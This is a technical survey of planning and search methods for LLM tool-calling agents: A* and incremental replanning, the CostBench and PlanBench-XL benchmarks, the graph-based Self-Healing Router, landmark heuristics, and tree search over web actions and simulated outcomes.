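An admissible heuristic stays admissible when prices rise, but it can overestimate after a price cut. If one link gets cheaper by d, no remaining cost falls by more than d, since a lowest-cost path uses a link at most once. The old h therefore overestimates by at most d, and the path A* returns costs at most d more than the best one. Subtracting d from every estimate, with a floor of 0, makes h admissible again. In the example d is 4, so h(B) becomes 1 and h(A) becomes 0, and A* finds the 4-cent path. The corrected heuristic is weaker, so after many price cuts it may be better to compute a new one.

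Prices or tools can also change halfway through a plan. If tracking goes up to 9 cents after the assistant has paid 2 cents for the database query, it can't recover those 2 cents. Finishing the old plan costs 9 more cents and switching to the email route costs 8, so the assistant should switch, for a total of 10. (The graph has no link from A to B, but the assistant can still search the email after querying the database.) The new search should start from the current state, including everything the agent has already learned.

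### Repairing a search instead of repeating it

Fejziaj, Hassona and Marszalek (2026) point out in a review of pathfinding in changing environments that an agent using classical A* has to plan a new path from scratch each time it meets a blocked route. Robotics researchers have long had methods that reuse the previous search. In *D\* Lite*, Koenig and Likhachev (2002) describe one called Lifelong Planning A* (LPA*), which handles changes in link costs as well as added or deleted links.

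LPA* keeps each point's path cost g from the last search. It also computes a second value for each point, the lowest sum of a predecessor's g and the cost of the link from that predecessor. When a link's price changes, the two values may differ at the point where the link ends. LPA* puts such points on a queue, ordered by the lower of the two values plus h, and works through the queue until the goal's cost is settled.

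In the parcel example, when the tracking price rises, the stored cost of G (6) no longer matches the new value (11). LPA* discards the 6, expands B, which the earlier search had left on the queue, and finds a cost of 8 for G. It doesn't expand S or A again. For the price cut, LPA* does no better than A* because it needs a consistent heuristic, and h(B) = 5 is no longer consistent with a 1-cent link to the goal.

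D* Lite adapts the method to a robot that moves while it plans. It stores distances to the goal instead of distances from the start, so most of them stay valid as the robot moves. Koenig and Likhachev found it at least as efficient as the older D* algorithm, which is ten to a hundred times faster than repeated A* searches.

An agent partway through a chain of tool calls is in much the same position as the robot. Whether repair is worthwhile depends on how much time and money each expansion takes. With a stored tool graph and a formula for h, a fresh search over a few hundred tools takes very little time. If every expansion needs a model call, as in ToolChain*, avoiding repeated expansions would save a significant amount of money.

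### Heuristics that change during the search

Some planners improve their heuristic during the search, for example by learning from the states they have already seen. The 1968 proof doesn't cover this because it assumes that h(n) stays the same. *A Formalism for Optimal Search with Dynamic Heuristics* (Christen, Pommerening and colleagues, 2025) notes that several planning systems relied on the classic result anyway, and proves a version that does apply.

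They write the heuristic as h(s, info), where s is a state and info is the information the search has gathered so far. They require that h(s, info) never exceed the true remaining cost from s, for any information the search could have gathered. A* then returns an optimal path. The usual proof still works because even an out-of-date h value on the open list did not overestimate the remaining cost when A* stored it.

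Changing heuristics cause more trouble for programs that expand each point only once. Consistency makes this safe when the heuristic is fixed but not when it changes, as an example from Christen and colleagues shows. A* puts a point on the list with priority 6 + 0. The point's h is then raised to 3, but its entry on the list keeps the old priority, so A* expands it too early. When A* later finds a lower-cost route to the point, it has to reopen the point or return a path that isn't the best. To avoid using old priorities, A* can check each point when removing it from the list and put it back if its h has gone up. If h is also consistent and never falls, no reopening is necessary.

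This theory assumes that link costs stay fixed and only the estimates change. When a price changes during a search, the true remaining cost changes too, so an estimate that was safe when A* stored it can become an overestimate. The path costs already on the list may also be wrong. The simplest safe approach is to search with a snapshot of the prices and check before each call whether they are still current.

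### Tools that may fail

A* returns a fixed list of calls and assumes that each call leads to one known state, but real tools can time out or return nothing. Suppose the tracking service finds no record of the parcel with probability q but still charges its 4 cents, and the assistant then has to use the email route for another 8 cents. Starting with the database then costs 6 + 8q cents on average, which is less than the email route only when q is below 25%. A* on the original prices would pick the database whatever q is. At q = 50%, that choice costs 10 cents on average, compared with 8 for the email route.

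If failures are brief and independent, the assistant can simply retry. Calling the service until it answers costs 4/(1 − q) cents on average, which is 5 cents at q = 20%. A planner can use 5 cents as the link's cost and run A* as before. A plan that falls back to a different tool can't be written as a single path, because the next call depends on the result of the last one. The planner needs a rule that covers each outcome, which planning researchers call a policy, such as "query the database, then try tracking, and if tracking finds nothing, search the email." MCTS can account for failures without listing them in advance, as long as the simulated tool calls in its rollouts fail about as often as the real ones.

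A common shortcut is to plan as if everything will work and replan after a failure. The robot in Koenig and Likhachev's paper does this, treating every unexplored cell as passable until it sees an obstacle. The shortcut works well when failures are rare or detours are short. But a planner that uses it never pays extra to avoid a risky tool, so it makes the same mistake as A* at q = 50%.

### How CostBench works

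In each CostBench task, an agent must find one travel item, such as a destination, a hotel or a restaurant, that matches a vaguely worded request. The agent must identify the preferences, search for candidates, filter them in one or more steps, and select one, in that order. An atomic tool does one step, while a composite tool does several consecutive steps in a single call. Since no single tool may cover the whole task, an agent can divide a five-step task into calls in 15 ways and an eight-step task in 127.

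Each atomic tool has a random price between 15 and 25 units, redrawn for every task. A composite tool costs the sum of its parts, plus or minus a small random amount. The tool descriptions include the prices, and the prompt instructs the agent to list every path, add up the costs and take the cheapest.

A shortened example with three steps and invented prices shows what the agent has to work out. At first, searching costs 20.06, filtering 18.40 and selecting 22.10. One composite tool searches and filters for 38.30, and another filters and selects for 40.62. Then all the prices change.

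| Path | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Search, filter, select | 20.06 + 18.40 + 22.10 = 60.56 | 16.20 + 23.50 + 19.00 = 58.70 |
| Search-and-filter, select | 38.30 + 22.10 = **60.40** | 39.85 + 19.00 = 58.85 |
| Search, filter-and-select | 20.06 + 40.62 = 60.68 | 16.20 + 42.38 = **58.58** |

Every path covers the same steps, so the atomic prices cancel out when paths are compared. Which path is cheapest depends only on the small random amounts in the composite tools' prices. An agent has to add up each path's prices to find it.

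The reference answers come from Dijkstra's algorithm. Each state in its graph is the set of information the agent has so far, and a tool call adds to that set without removing anything. When something changes during a task, Dijkstra's algorithm runs again from the agent's current state on the updated graph. The complete reference path joins the segments from these runs.

### Exact-match rates without disruptions

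The main measure is the exact-match rate, the percentage of tasks in which the agent's calls are identical to the reference path. It leaves out runs that never reached the goal and ignores failed calls, so it measures the choice of path more than general competence with tools. *CostBench* compares the models with a greedy rule that always takes the tool with the lowest price per step.

| Model | Five steps | Eight steps |
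|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | not reported |
| Greedy rule | 10.8% | 3.4% |

Models that listed more of the possible paths did better. All of them listed a smaller share on longer tasks, which fits the growth in the number of possible paths from 15 to 127. Performance also improved when the researchers increased the random variation in the prices of composite tools, because bigger price differences made the best path easier to spot.

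GPT-4o found the exact best path in only 14% of tasks, but its errors cost less than that rate suggests. A five-step task costs about 100 units on average. Excluding runs with redundant calls, GPT-4o overspent by an average of 0.23 units, or about a quarter of a percent. With those runs included, the average rose to 1.18 units. If tool prices differed by a factor of ten, a bad choice would cost much more, though a model might also find the right choice much easier to make.

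### The four disruptions

CostBench can disrupt a task in four ways, and agents receive a message about only two of them. It measures how much each disruption changes the best path by counting the calls that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the reference path into the new one, as a share of the calls in the reference path.

| Disruption | Announced? | What happens | Change in the best path |
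|---|---|---|---|
| Banned tool | Yes | The tool the agent tries to call becomes unavailable | 0.538 |
| Changed preference | Yes | The user wants something different | 0.295 |
| Changed prices | No | All tools get new random prices | 0.378 |
| Removed tools | No | Composite tools of a certain length disappear | 0.214 |

Price changes hurt the models most. GPT-5's exact-match rate fell by about 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 matched the best path in 34.9% of tasks. Banning tools changed the best path more, but lowered these two models' rates by only about 5 to 10 points. Repeated changes lowered rates further. On seven-step tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from about 45% to nearly 10% after three price changes, and Qwen3-14B fell to zero after two.

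*CostBench* attributes the gap between price changes and bans to the fact that price changes are unannounced, so a model has to detect them before it can replan. That is plausible, and the models had a fair chance to detect them because the prompt told them to check the tools for changes at every step. Another explanation is that a price change requires more recalculation. After a ban, the model's earlier cost totals are still correct, and it can move to the next-cheapest path on its list. After a price change, every total is wrong and the model has to start again. The results for removed tools also count against lack of notice as the full explanation. Those tools disappeared without notice too, but their removal had no consistent effect, probably because it left fewer paths to compare. Testing an announced price change would help separate failing to notice from failing to recalculate, but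 none of the four disruptions does this.

### What the benchmark says about search

The agents in CostBench plan by writing out paths and adding prices in text, so the scores don't show how A* or any other search algorithm performs when prices or tools change. Dijkstra's algorithm would score 100% if given the current prices, because it produces the reference answers.

*CostBench* correctly argues that such an algorithm can't replace an LLM, since it can't interpret a vague request, but the two can share the work. According to its appendix, the user's preferences determine only the first tool's settings and don't affect the rest of the path. An LLM could therefore interpret the request, while ordinary code checks the prices before each call and reruns the shortest-path search whenever one has changed. The Self-Healing Router, which reroutes using live costs, divides the work in a similar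 way. For tasks like these, with a known tool graph and published prices, this arrangement looks better than asking an LLM to do the arithmetic.

The benchmark also covers only travel planning, always puts the steps in a fixed order, and leaves out response times and random failures, as the paper acknowledges. Its published scores are for models from 2025 and earlier, and GPT-5 is still the strongest model in the version that Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) published at the ACL conference in July 2026. Newer models would probably do better, at least on the arithmetic.

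### Newer evidence on silent failures

Results from 2026 suggest that stronger models still have trouble with unannounced changes. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools, which the agents had to find through a search function. The tools have no prices, and the score is the percentage of correct final answers. With nothing blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.9%. Blocking every route except one cut GPT-5.4's score to around 30%, or to 11.4% when the remaining route was the longest.

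*PlanBench-XL* also includes the kind of controlled comparison that CostBench lacks, but for tool failures instead of prices. It kept the blocked tools the same and varied only how the replacements failed. Some returned an error message, some did a related but different job, and some returned a useless value without warning, such as a refund status of "tuna". These silent failures led to the lowest accuracy in every model tested this way, so the lack of warning itself lowers accuracy, even when the amount of replanning is the same.

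A search algorithm alone wouldn't solve this problem. Dijkstra's algorithm would treat the call that returned "tuna" as a completed step and continue, unless a separate check compared the value with the list of possible refund statuses.

Agents also overlook useful tools they found earlier, and search could help more with this weakness. In the failed runs without blocking, 78% of the unproductive calls came after the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. Often it had found that tool much earlier and was now choosing among its most recent search results. A* would keep the earlier tool on its open list and return to it once the current branch looked more expensive. When agents were told to continue after a wrong answer, up to five times, most models gained less than 5 points.

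Telling agents the prices isn't enough to keep them within a budget. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, exceeded its budget in 32.8% of tasks even with explicit feedback on costs. A planner that ran alongside the agent and estimated the cost of its next steps did better, but moderately increased the running time.

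## Self-Healing Router: recomputing the path when a tool fails

CostBench reruns a shortest-path search after every change, but only to grade the agents. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) makes the search part of the agent. The Self-Healing Router plans a path through a small graph of tools with Dijkstra's algorithm and recomputes it when a tool fails. It calls the LLM mainly when the graph has no path to the goal.

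Bholani designed Self-Healing Router as a middle way between two common kinds of agent. A ReAct agent passes every error back to the model, so each decision takes a model call. A fixed workflow chooses its steps without model calls because developers write the transitions in advance with a framework such as LangGraph, but they have to foresee each failure. Eight tools that can each be up or down have 256 combinations, and developers usually write fallbacks only for single failures.

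### From a failed call to a new path

Several small programs, which Bholani calls health monitors, watch the system in parallel. One works out what the user wants, one flags risky requests and one checks whether the tools respond. They use simple rules instead of an LLM. Each gives its signal a priority, and the agent acts on the signal with the highest priority. A broken tool gets a priority of 0.99, and recovery then takes four steps.

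1. The monitor detects a timeout, an error response or a refused connection.
2. The router sets the cost of every link touching the failed tool to infinity.
3. Dijkstra's algorithm reruns from the current point in the task to the goal.
4. The agent continues along the new path and keeps the work it has finished. If no path with a finite cost remains, the router asks the LLM to suggest a lesser goal.

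In the paper's refund example, the agent looks up the customer's record, refunds the money through the payment company Stripe and confirms by email. Razorpay, another payment company, is the backup for Stripe, and a text message is the backup for email. A link has a weight of 2 if it leads to a backup and 1 otherwise.

| Tools down | Cheapest path | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | record, Stripe, email, goal | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
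| Stripe | record, Razorpay, email, goal | 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Stripe and email | record, Razorpay, text message, goal | 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Stripe and Razorpay | none | the LLM decides |

The backups are in the graph from the beginning, and Dijkstra's algorithm ignores them as long as the cheaper tools work.

The new search should start from the last tool that succeeded. Suppose email fails after Stripe has sent the money. A search from Stripe finds the text message, at a further path cost of 3, and the customer gets one refund. A search from the beginning would send the agent through a payment tool again. The pseudocode in Bholani's appendix mistakenly restarts from the failed tool. It has just set the cost of that tool's links to infinity, so the search could never find a usable path and every failure would go to the LLM. The main text describes the version that works.

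The priority rule can also let an outage hide a risk alert. In one of Bholani's examples, a request for a $15,000 refund triggers a risk alert at 0.95, which outranks the ordinary signal at 0.90, so the agent escalates the request. If Stripe is down at the same moment, the outage signal outranks both at 0.99, and the agent looks for another way to pay. The risk alert then goes unheeded unless the monitors run again before the payment. A safer design would let a risk alert stop a payment whatever else is going wrong.

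### Nineteen scenarios with a simulated model

Bholani tested the router on 19 scenarios with three shapes of graph. The seven customer support scenarios use a straight chain of steps. In the six travel scenarios, some bookings depend on earlier ones, and in the six content moderation scenarios, several classifiers feed a single queue.

| Method | Correct | Model calls | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
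| Self-Healing Router | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| ReAct | 19 | 123 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow in LangGraph | 16 | 0 | 3 |

In two of the silent failures, email and text messages were both down, and the workflow finished without telling the customer about the refund. In the third, it booked a trip and never sent the confirmation. Bholani argues that a workflow can't easily guard against such cases, because its final checks would have to list every combination of failures. But a single check that some message had been sent would have caught all three. The router's real advantage is that its search includes this check, so a developer can't forget to write it.

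The test used mock tools and a deterministic stand-in for the LLM, so the counts measure how often each program reached a point where it would consult a model. ReAct's perfect score also comes from this simulation. A real model might need fewer calls, because it can request several tools in one response, or more if it misreads an error. The counts cover only decisions about routing and recovery, not the calls that read the request or write the email, so the 93% reduction doesn't mean a 93% lower bill.

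Most of the saving in calls has little to do with failures. When nothing went wrong, ReAct made 4 calls for a refund, 5 for a trip and 6 for a moderation task. At those rates it would have made 94 calls over the 19 scenarios without any failures. When one tool failed, it needed one more call. Bholani nevertheless puts each recovery at 3 to 5 calls and projects about 2,000 extra calls a day for a company with 10,000 daily tasks and a 5% failure rate. The scenario counts suggest about 500, or one extra call per failure.

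According to the abstract, the router calls the LLM only when no path exists. Of its 9 calls, 6 came when the graph had no path left, but the other 3 followed risk alerts.

The moderation results show a deeper problem with shortest paths. The router made two tool calls in every moderation scenario, while ReAct made five or six. A shortest path needs only one route to the queue, so the router presumably ran one classifier and skipped the others even when all of them worked. A post with harmless text and a forbidden image could get through. Bholani counts these outcomes as correct. A graph like CostBench's would avoid the problem, because its goal could require results from all three classifiers.

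### What the monitors miss

This is one author's test on hand-made graphs of 5 to 8 nodes, and it assumes the monitors never make mistakes. It covers outages but not tools that return wrong data. The paper claims that every failure leads to a logged reroute or an explicit escalation, but this holds only for failures that a monitor detects. For example, a refund status of "tuna", like the one in PlanBench-XL, would count as a success.

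*When Tools Fail* (2026) is a benchmark of how agents recover from tool faults, including corrupted data. One of its prompts has the agent check that fields are present, values make sense and types match what the next step needs. Ordinary code can check for missing fields and wrong types, but judging whether a value makes sense may take a model call after each tool call, which would cancel much of the router's saving.

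The router also has only one remedy, which is to find another path. In the published pseudocode, a single failed call rules out a tool, so a brief network fault sends the agent to the more expensive backup. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a system that matches the remedy to the failure, such as retrying, repairing one step or substituting a tool. With one recovery attempt allowed, it succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for replanning everything and 85.3% for retrying alone. Full replanning can discard useful partial work, which is a good reason to restart from the current point, as the router does.

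### Live link costs

Link costs in the test were fixed at 1 or 2 and changed only to infinity. For real use, Bholani proposes, but did not test, a cost that follows live measurements:

cost = base cost × latency × reliability × rate limit × availability

The availability factor is 1 for a working tool and infinity for a broken one. The other live factors rise as the tool slows down, fails more often or nears its usage limit. Suppose Stripe takes four times as long as usual and its latency factor rises from 1 to 4. The link to Stripe now has a weight of 4 and the link to Razorpay has a weight of 2, so the agent switches to Razorpay even though Stripe still works.

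Multiplying the base cost makes sense for reliability, because retries multiply a tool's average price, as in the parcel example. It makes less sense for latency. If two tools slow down from one second to two, the formula adds 1 to the cost of a tool with base cost 1 and 5 to the cost of a tool with base cost 5, although the customer waits one extra second in both cases. Adding a fixed amount per second of delay would treat both tools equally. Routers trained on data can learn such weights, but here someone has to set them.

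### Rerunning the search or repairing it

Bholani expects one agent's graph to have 5 to 50 tools and 10 to 100 links. Dijkstra's algorithm searches a graph of that size in less than a millisecond, while a typical tool call takes 50 to 2,000 milliseconds. The router can therefore run a new search for every request and after every failure without adding much delay. Because the algorithm uses no heuristic (h = 0), there is also no estimate that could become too high when a link's weight drops.

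Restarting the search is slow and expensive in a planner like ToolChain*, where every expansion needs a model call. At 0.4 seconds per call, which is in the range Bholani assumes, repeating a search with 20 expansions takes 8 seconds and adds the price of 20 more calls.

The classical way to recompute a path is incremental search, which repairs the results of an earlier search, as LPA* and D* Lite do. In the refund graph, D* Lite's stored distances to the goal are 1 for email and the text message, 2 for Stripe and Razorpay, 3 for the customer record and 4 for the start. If email fails just after Stripe has issued the refund, D* Lite uses the text message's stored distance to raise Stripe's distance to 3. It doesn't need to update the customer record or the start because the agent has already passed them. But a fresh search from Stripe only has to examine Stripe, the text message and the goal,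 so repair saves nothing on a graph this small.

Repairing an earlier search can save more work on larger graphs. In tests on grids of up to 40 by 40 cells, Koenig and Likhachev found that A* from scratch needed over seven times as many expansions as D* Lite. They later qualified this in a comment on *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain* (2005). In the tests, A* had replanned whenever the robot saw a new obstacle. If it replans only when something blocks the current path, D* Lite loses its advantage on small grids.

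Sabbadini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replanning from Scratch*, found a case where repair did much worse than planning afresh. In a simulated robot navigation task with 0.1 seconds for each plan, a fast planner that started afresh each time reached the goal in all 50 attempts. A planner built for repair never reached it, because updating its stored tree took too long. Robot motion is very different from tool calls, but the researchers also note that repair methods need to know which links have changed, which applies to both. The router's monitors provide this information for outages. After an unannounced price change, the agent has to reread every price to find what changed, and by then a fresh search of a small graph adds almost no work.

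Repair is more attractive when finding a link's cost requires a model call or a slow request. *Lazy Incremental Search for Efficient Replanning with Bounded Suboptimality Guarantees* (2022) presents GD*, which gives changed links an optimistic provisional cost and looks up the real one only when the search needs it. In one replanning example, D* Lite evaluated 82 links and GD* evaluated 4. GD* expanded more points, 18 instead of 7, which is worthwhile if expanding points takes little work and checking links takes a lot.

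### Estimates for a graph without a map

A graph as large as ParaAgent's could make a heuristic worthwhile again. But tools have no positions on a map, so the heuristic can't use straight-line distance. Goldberg and Harrelson (2003), in *Computing the Shortest Path*, get the estimate from the graph itself. They choose a few points as landmarks and compute in advance the lowest cost between every point and each landmark, in both directions.

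The estimate then follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that the cheapest direct route never costs more than a detour. Suppose point n is 10 cents from landmark L, and the goal G is 3 cents from L. Getting from n to G must cost at least 7 cents. If it cost less, the agent could reach L through G for under 10. With d(x, y) as the lowest cost from x to y, the full estimate is

h(n) = the largest value, over all landmarks L, of d(n, L) − d(G, L) and d(L, G) − d(L, n)

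Each difference is a lower bound on the remaining cost, so the largest is too, which makes h admissible. On road maps, Goldberg and Harrelson's algorithm typically examined about 10,000 points to find a path of 1,000 points in a graph of 3 million. Landmarks are useful when many goals share one graph. If every request has the same goal, one backward run of Dijkstra's algorithm from that goal gives the exact remaining cost from every point.

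*LLM-Aided A* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs*, from June 2026, combines 20 landmarks with waypoints that GPT-4.1 suggests after reading the graph's list of links. On road graphs with 1,000 points, steering toward the waypoints cut the average number of expansions from 76.4 to 39.2 but lengthened paths by an average of 0.66 links. Greedy search by h alone needed 43.5 expansions, but its paths were 3.92 links longer. The landmark estimates also helped the model choose waypoints, which saved 49% of expansions when the prompt included the estimates and only 15% when it didn't.

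This probably isn't worth doing for a stored graph. It saves about 37 expansions, each a few quick table lookups, but requires a model call with the whole graph in the prompt. The paper doesn't compare running times, and every link in its tests has weight 1, so it has no evidence about links with different prices. Its landmark formula also takes the absolute difference of distances to the landmark, which is guaranteed not to overestimate only when distances are the same in both directions. If n is 1 cent from L, G is 10 cents from L and n is 1 cent from G, the formula estimates 9 cents for a remaining cost of 1 cent. Since tool dependencies usually run one way, a tool graph needs Goldberg and Harrelson's version of the formula.

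### When stored distances stop being valid

Like the heuristic in the parcel example, landmark estimates stay safe as long as no link's cost drops below what it was when the distances were computed. Delling and Wagner (2007), in *Landmark-Based Routing in Dynamic Graphs*, measured how much rising costs slow the search. On a map of Western Europe with 16 landmarks, making 1,000 random roads ten times slower increased the number of points searched by about 4%. Doing the same to 1,000 stretches of motorway increased it by about 256%, because most long routes use motorways.

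Delling and Wagner therefore compute the distances for empty roads, since traffic can only make a trip longer. For tools, the planner can compute them as if every tool were working and at its lowest expected price. The estimates then stay safe when the router reroutes, because a failure raises a link's weight to infinity and a recovery returns it to its old value. A discount below the expected minimum can make the estimates unsafe, and so can a new tool, which is in effect a link whose weight has dropped from infinity. The planner then has to compute the distances again, with two runs of Dijkstra's algorithm for each landmark.

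## Tree search over an agent's actions: live websites and imagined outcomes

The Self-Healing Router plans on a map made in advance. An agent has no such map of a website, so it often can't tell where a button leads until it presses it. A planner can press the button and, if the result is bad, go back and try another. Or it can ask a language model to predict the result and search among the predictions. Acting on the live site shows what actually happens, but it takes time and some actions can't be undone. Searching among predictions does no harm, but a plan built on a wrong prediction can fail when the agent carries it out.

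### Best-first search on live websites

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) describes a search that takes real actions. Koh and colleagues tested it on WebArena, the benchmark from the R2D2 experiments, and on VisualWebArena, whose 910 tasks also require the agent to interpret images. Both benchmarks run on private copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services.

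Each state is the web page that results from a particular sequence of actions. The search keeps a queue of states and repeats four steps.

1. Take the state with the highest score off the queue and bring the browser to it.
2. Score the state. GPT-4o reads the task and recent screenshots and judges whether the agent has succeeded (1), has not succeeded but is on the right track (0.5), or has failed (0). The score is the average of 20 such judgments.
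3. Stop if the score passes a threshold or the search has scored 20 states.
4. Otherwise, sample 20 proposals for the next action, keep the five most frequent, and add the five resulting states to the queue.

The agent then moves to the best state found and, if the task is unfinished, starts a new search from there. Each search goes at most five actions deep.

Koh and colleagues call the method loosely inspired by A*, but it has no path cost g. A page ten clicks away ranks the same as a page two clicks away if both look equally close to success. New states enter the queue with their parent's score, because scoring each one immediately would mean moving the browser to all of them. Suppose a product page scores 0.5, so its five successors wait at 0.5. If the first one visited scores 0.9, its own successors enter the queue at 0.9, ahead of the other four, which the search may never visit.

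Moving between branches is the slow part of the search. The browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text typed into a form, so the agent resets the site to its starting state and repeats every action that led to the target state.

### Gains and costs with GPT-4o

On VisualWebArena, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%, a relative gain of 39.7%. On WebArena, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%, a relative gain of 28.0%. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain. Llama 3 70B improved more on VisualWebArena, from 7.6% to 16.7%, but GPT-4o scored the states in that test. When a weaker open model scored them instead, Llama 3 70B reached 13.5%.

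Koh and colleagues varied the judge on a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks.

| How the search scores states | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 judgments | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

Averaging more judgments raises the success rate more than adding search with a single judgment does. Even with a perfect success check, the agent fails more than half the tasks, either because the model never proposes the right action or because the solution takes more than five actions.

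Much of the gain also depends on a large budget. With at most five states scored per search, tree search solved 32.0% of tasks. A simpler method, which runs several complete attempts and has the same judge pick one, leveled off at about 30% with seven attempts. Koh and colleagues estimate that five attempts take about as much computation as the five-state search, so at that budget tree search solves about four more tasks out of 200.

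The paper estimates that the 20-state search adds up to 20 model calls per search, which understates how much text the model has to generate. Scoring 20 states takes 400 judgments and expanding the first 19 takes up to 380 proposals, so the model may sample up to 780 answers before the agent commits to anything. A proposal costs about twice as much as a judgment. The paper gives no running times but reports that tasks take significantly longer, which is consistent with the 33.8 steps per task in the R2D2 comparison.

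Better handling of web pages has helped more than search has. Koh and colleagues list AgentOccam, which improves the format in which the model sees pages and chooses actions, at 43.1% on WebArena without tree search. They plausibly argue that the two approaches could be combined, but their experiments used only simple agents.

### MCTS with real actions

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to MCTS in a method called LATS. At a selected state, the agent samples five next actions, carries out all five, and scores each one after seeing its result. The score combines the model's own rating with the share of samples that proposed the same action. The rollout then continues from the best child until the attempt ends. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and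 later attempts include that note in the model's input.

On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly as a plain ReAct agent and 63% with LATS. Taking the best of 250 ReAct attempts gave 42%, so tree search helped more than repetition alone. But the test environment gives the agent feedback on whether each answer is right, so the search can continue until it finds a correct one. Few real users could give that feedback. The gain was smaller on WebShop, a simulated store where the agent has to buy a product matching a description. LATS bought a product that met every requirement in 38% of 50 tasks, compared with 28% for ReAct.

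*WebPilot* runs many small searches instead of one large one. A planner divides the task into subtasks, such as "open the members page" and "extract the email address," and each subtask gets its own MCTS with at most 10 nodes. The model gives every action two scores from 0 to 10, one for the action's effect and one for the promise of the resulting page. Zhang, Ma and colleagues say A* inspired this split. The backup phase passes up the best child's value instead of the average, so one good continuation is enough to give a state a high value.

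With GPT-4o, WebPilot solved 37.2% of WebArena tasks, nearly twice the rate of Koh and colleagues' search. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from MCTS, because the researchers never replaced the tree search with a plain agent working on the same subtasks. When they removed the planner, success on tasks that WebPilot had previously solved fell to 48% for finding information and 24% for interacting with a site. They also removed the controller, which checks whether a subtask is complete, and two kinds of written feedback.

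### Actions that backtracking cannot undo

Both LATS and the best-first search need to return to earlier states. On HotPotQA this is easy because reading Wikipedia changes nothing, so the agent can restore a state by putting the earlier text back into the model's input. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that not every environment allows this.

Purchases are the clearest problem because resetting the browser does not cancel an order. Replaying the path to any page beyond the order confirmation repeats the purchase, so a search that visits three branches beyond that point could place three orders. Sent messages have the same problem, and branches could also contradict each other, with one emailing a customer to confirm a refund and another emailing the same customer to refuse it.

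A site can also change without the agent doing anything. Koh and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, which is reasonable for a private copy of a website with a single visitor. On a live site, someone else may buy the last item, or a new post may push the others down the list. Clicking the third result again would then open a different page, and the score in the queue would be for a page the agent can no longer reach. The search could detect the change by comparing each replayed page with the one the agent saw before, but it would still have to discard the scores.

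Koh and colleagues suggest using a classifier or handwritten rules to stop the search from expanding destructive actions. The goal of the search then has to be the last safe state, such as a full shopping basket or a finished draft, and the agent takes the final action once, after the search ends. This works only when the irreversible action comes at the end. If the agent needs the order number to book a delivery slot, it can't explore the booking without placing the order.

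Backtracking is much easier when the agent's work consists of files and data. In *ML-Tool-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for planning machine-learning tasks, each node of the search tree stores only the objects that its own tool call produced. Branches therefore can't overwrite each other's data, and the search can switch between them without repeating any calls.

### SPIRAL: searching through predicted outcomes

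*SPIRAL* (Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) avoids irreversible actions during the search by simulating tool calls instead of executing them. It gives one language model three roles inside MCTS. The Planner proposes the next tool call, the Simulator writes a one-line prediction of what the tool would return, and the Critic rates the plan so far from 0 to 1. Each new node therefore takes three model calls.

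The reward for a new node is

R = α · R_base + (1 − α) · ρ

where R_base is a basic check that the call is valid, ρ is the Critic's rating, and α is 0.5. If a call passes the check with a value of 1 and the Critic gives it 0.4, the reward is 0.7. This reward is dense, meaning that every node receives one. With a sparse reward, the search would learn nothing until a plan was complete. Because the Critic rates unfinished plans, SPIRAL can also skip the rollout and look only one step ahead.

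Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues tested SPIRAL on two parts of TaskBench, a set of tool-planning tasks. One part, DailyLifeAPIs, covers errands such as booking a hotel or sending a package. With Llama 4 Maverick, SPIRAL scored 83.6% on DailyLifeAPIs and LATS scored 67.4%. Each method was run only on the tasks that a single chain-of-thought plan had failed, but its score also counts the tasks that plan had solved. Since the single plan solves about 58% of the tasks, SPIRAL solved roughly 61% of the remaining ones and LATS roughly 22%. Outside a benchmark, a system would need a way to detect which plans had failed before starting the search.

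The 16-point lead is also the largest in the DailyLifeAPIs tests. SPIRAL beat LATS by 96.2% to 87.8% with Phi 4, and by 99.7% to 96.5% with Qwen 2.5 72B. A single plan from Qwen already solved about 90% of the tasks, so search could add little.

Standard MCTS did not improve with more iterations. With Llama 3.3 70B, it scored 87.6% after 15 iterations and 86.3% after 50, while SPIRAL scored 98.4%. However, SPIRAL's tree may be narrow. Its pseudocode adds one child whenever the search reaches a leaf, but doesn't specify how many children a node needs before it stops being a leaf. If one is enough, the tree becomes a single chain, with no alternative branches to choose between.

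### What a wrong prediction does to the search

The prompts in the longer preprint version of *SPIRAL* (2025) include a rule that the Planner must copy the Simulator's output exactly into the arguments of the next call. SPIRAL can therefore plan to convert text to speech and then clean up the audio, even though the second call needs the name of a file that doesn't exist yet. Without the Simulator, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 69.5% on the HuggingFace part of TaskBench, where tools often process each other's output. On DailyLifeAPIs, where many errands are independent, it fell only from 98.4% to 92.9%.

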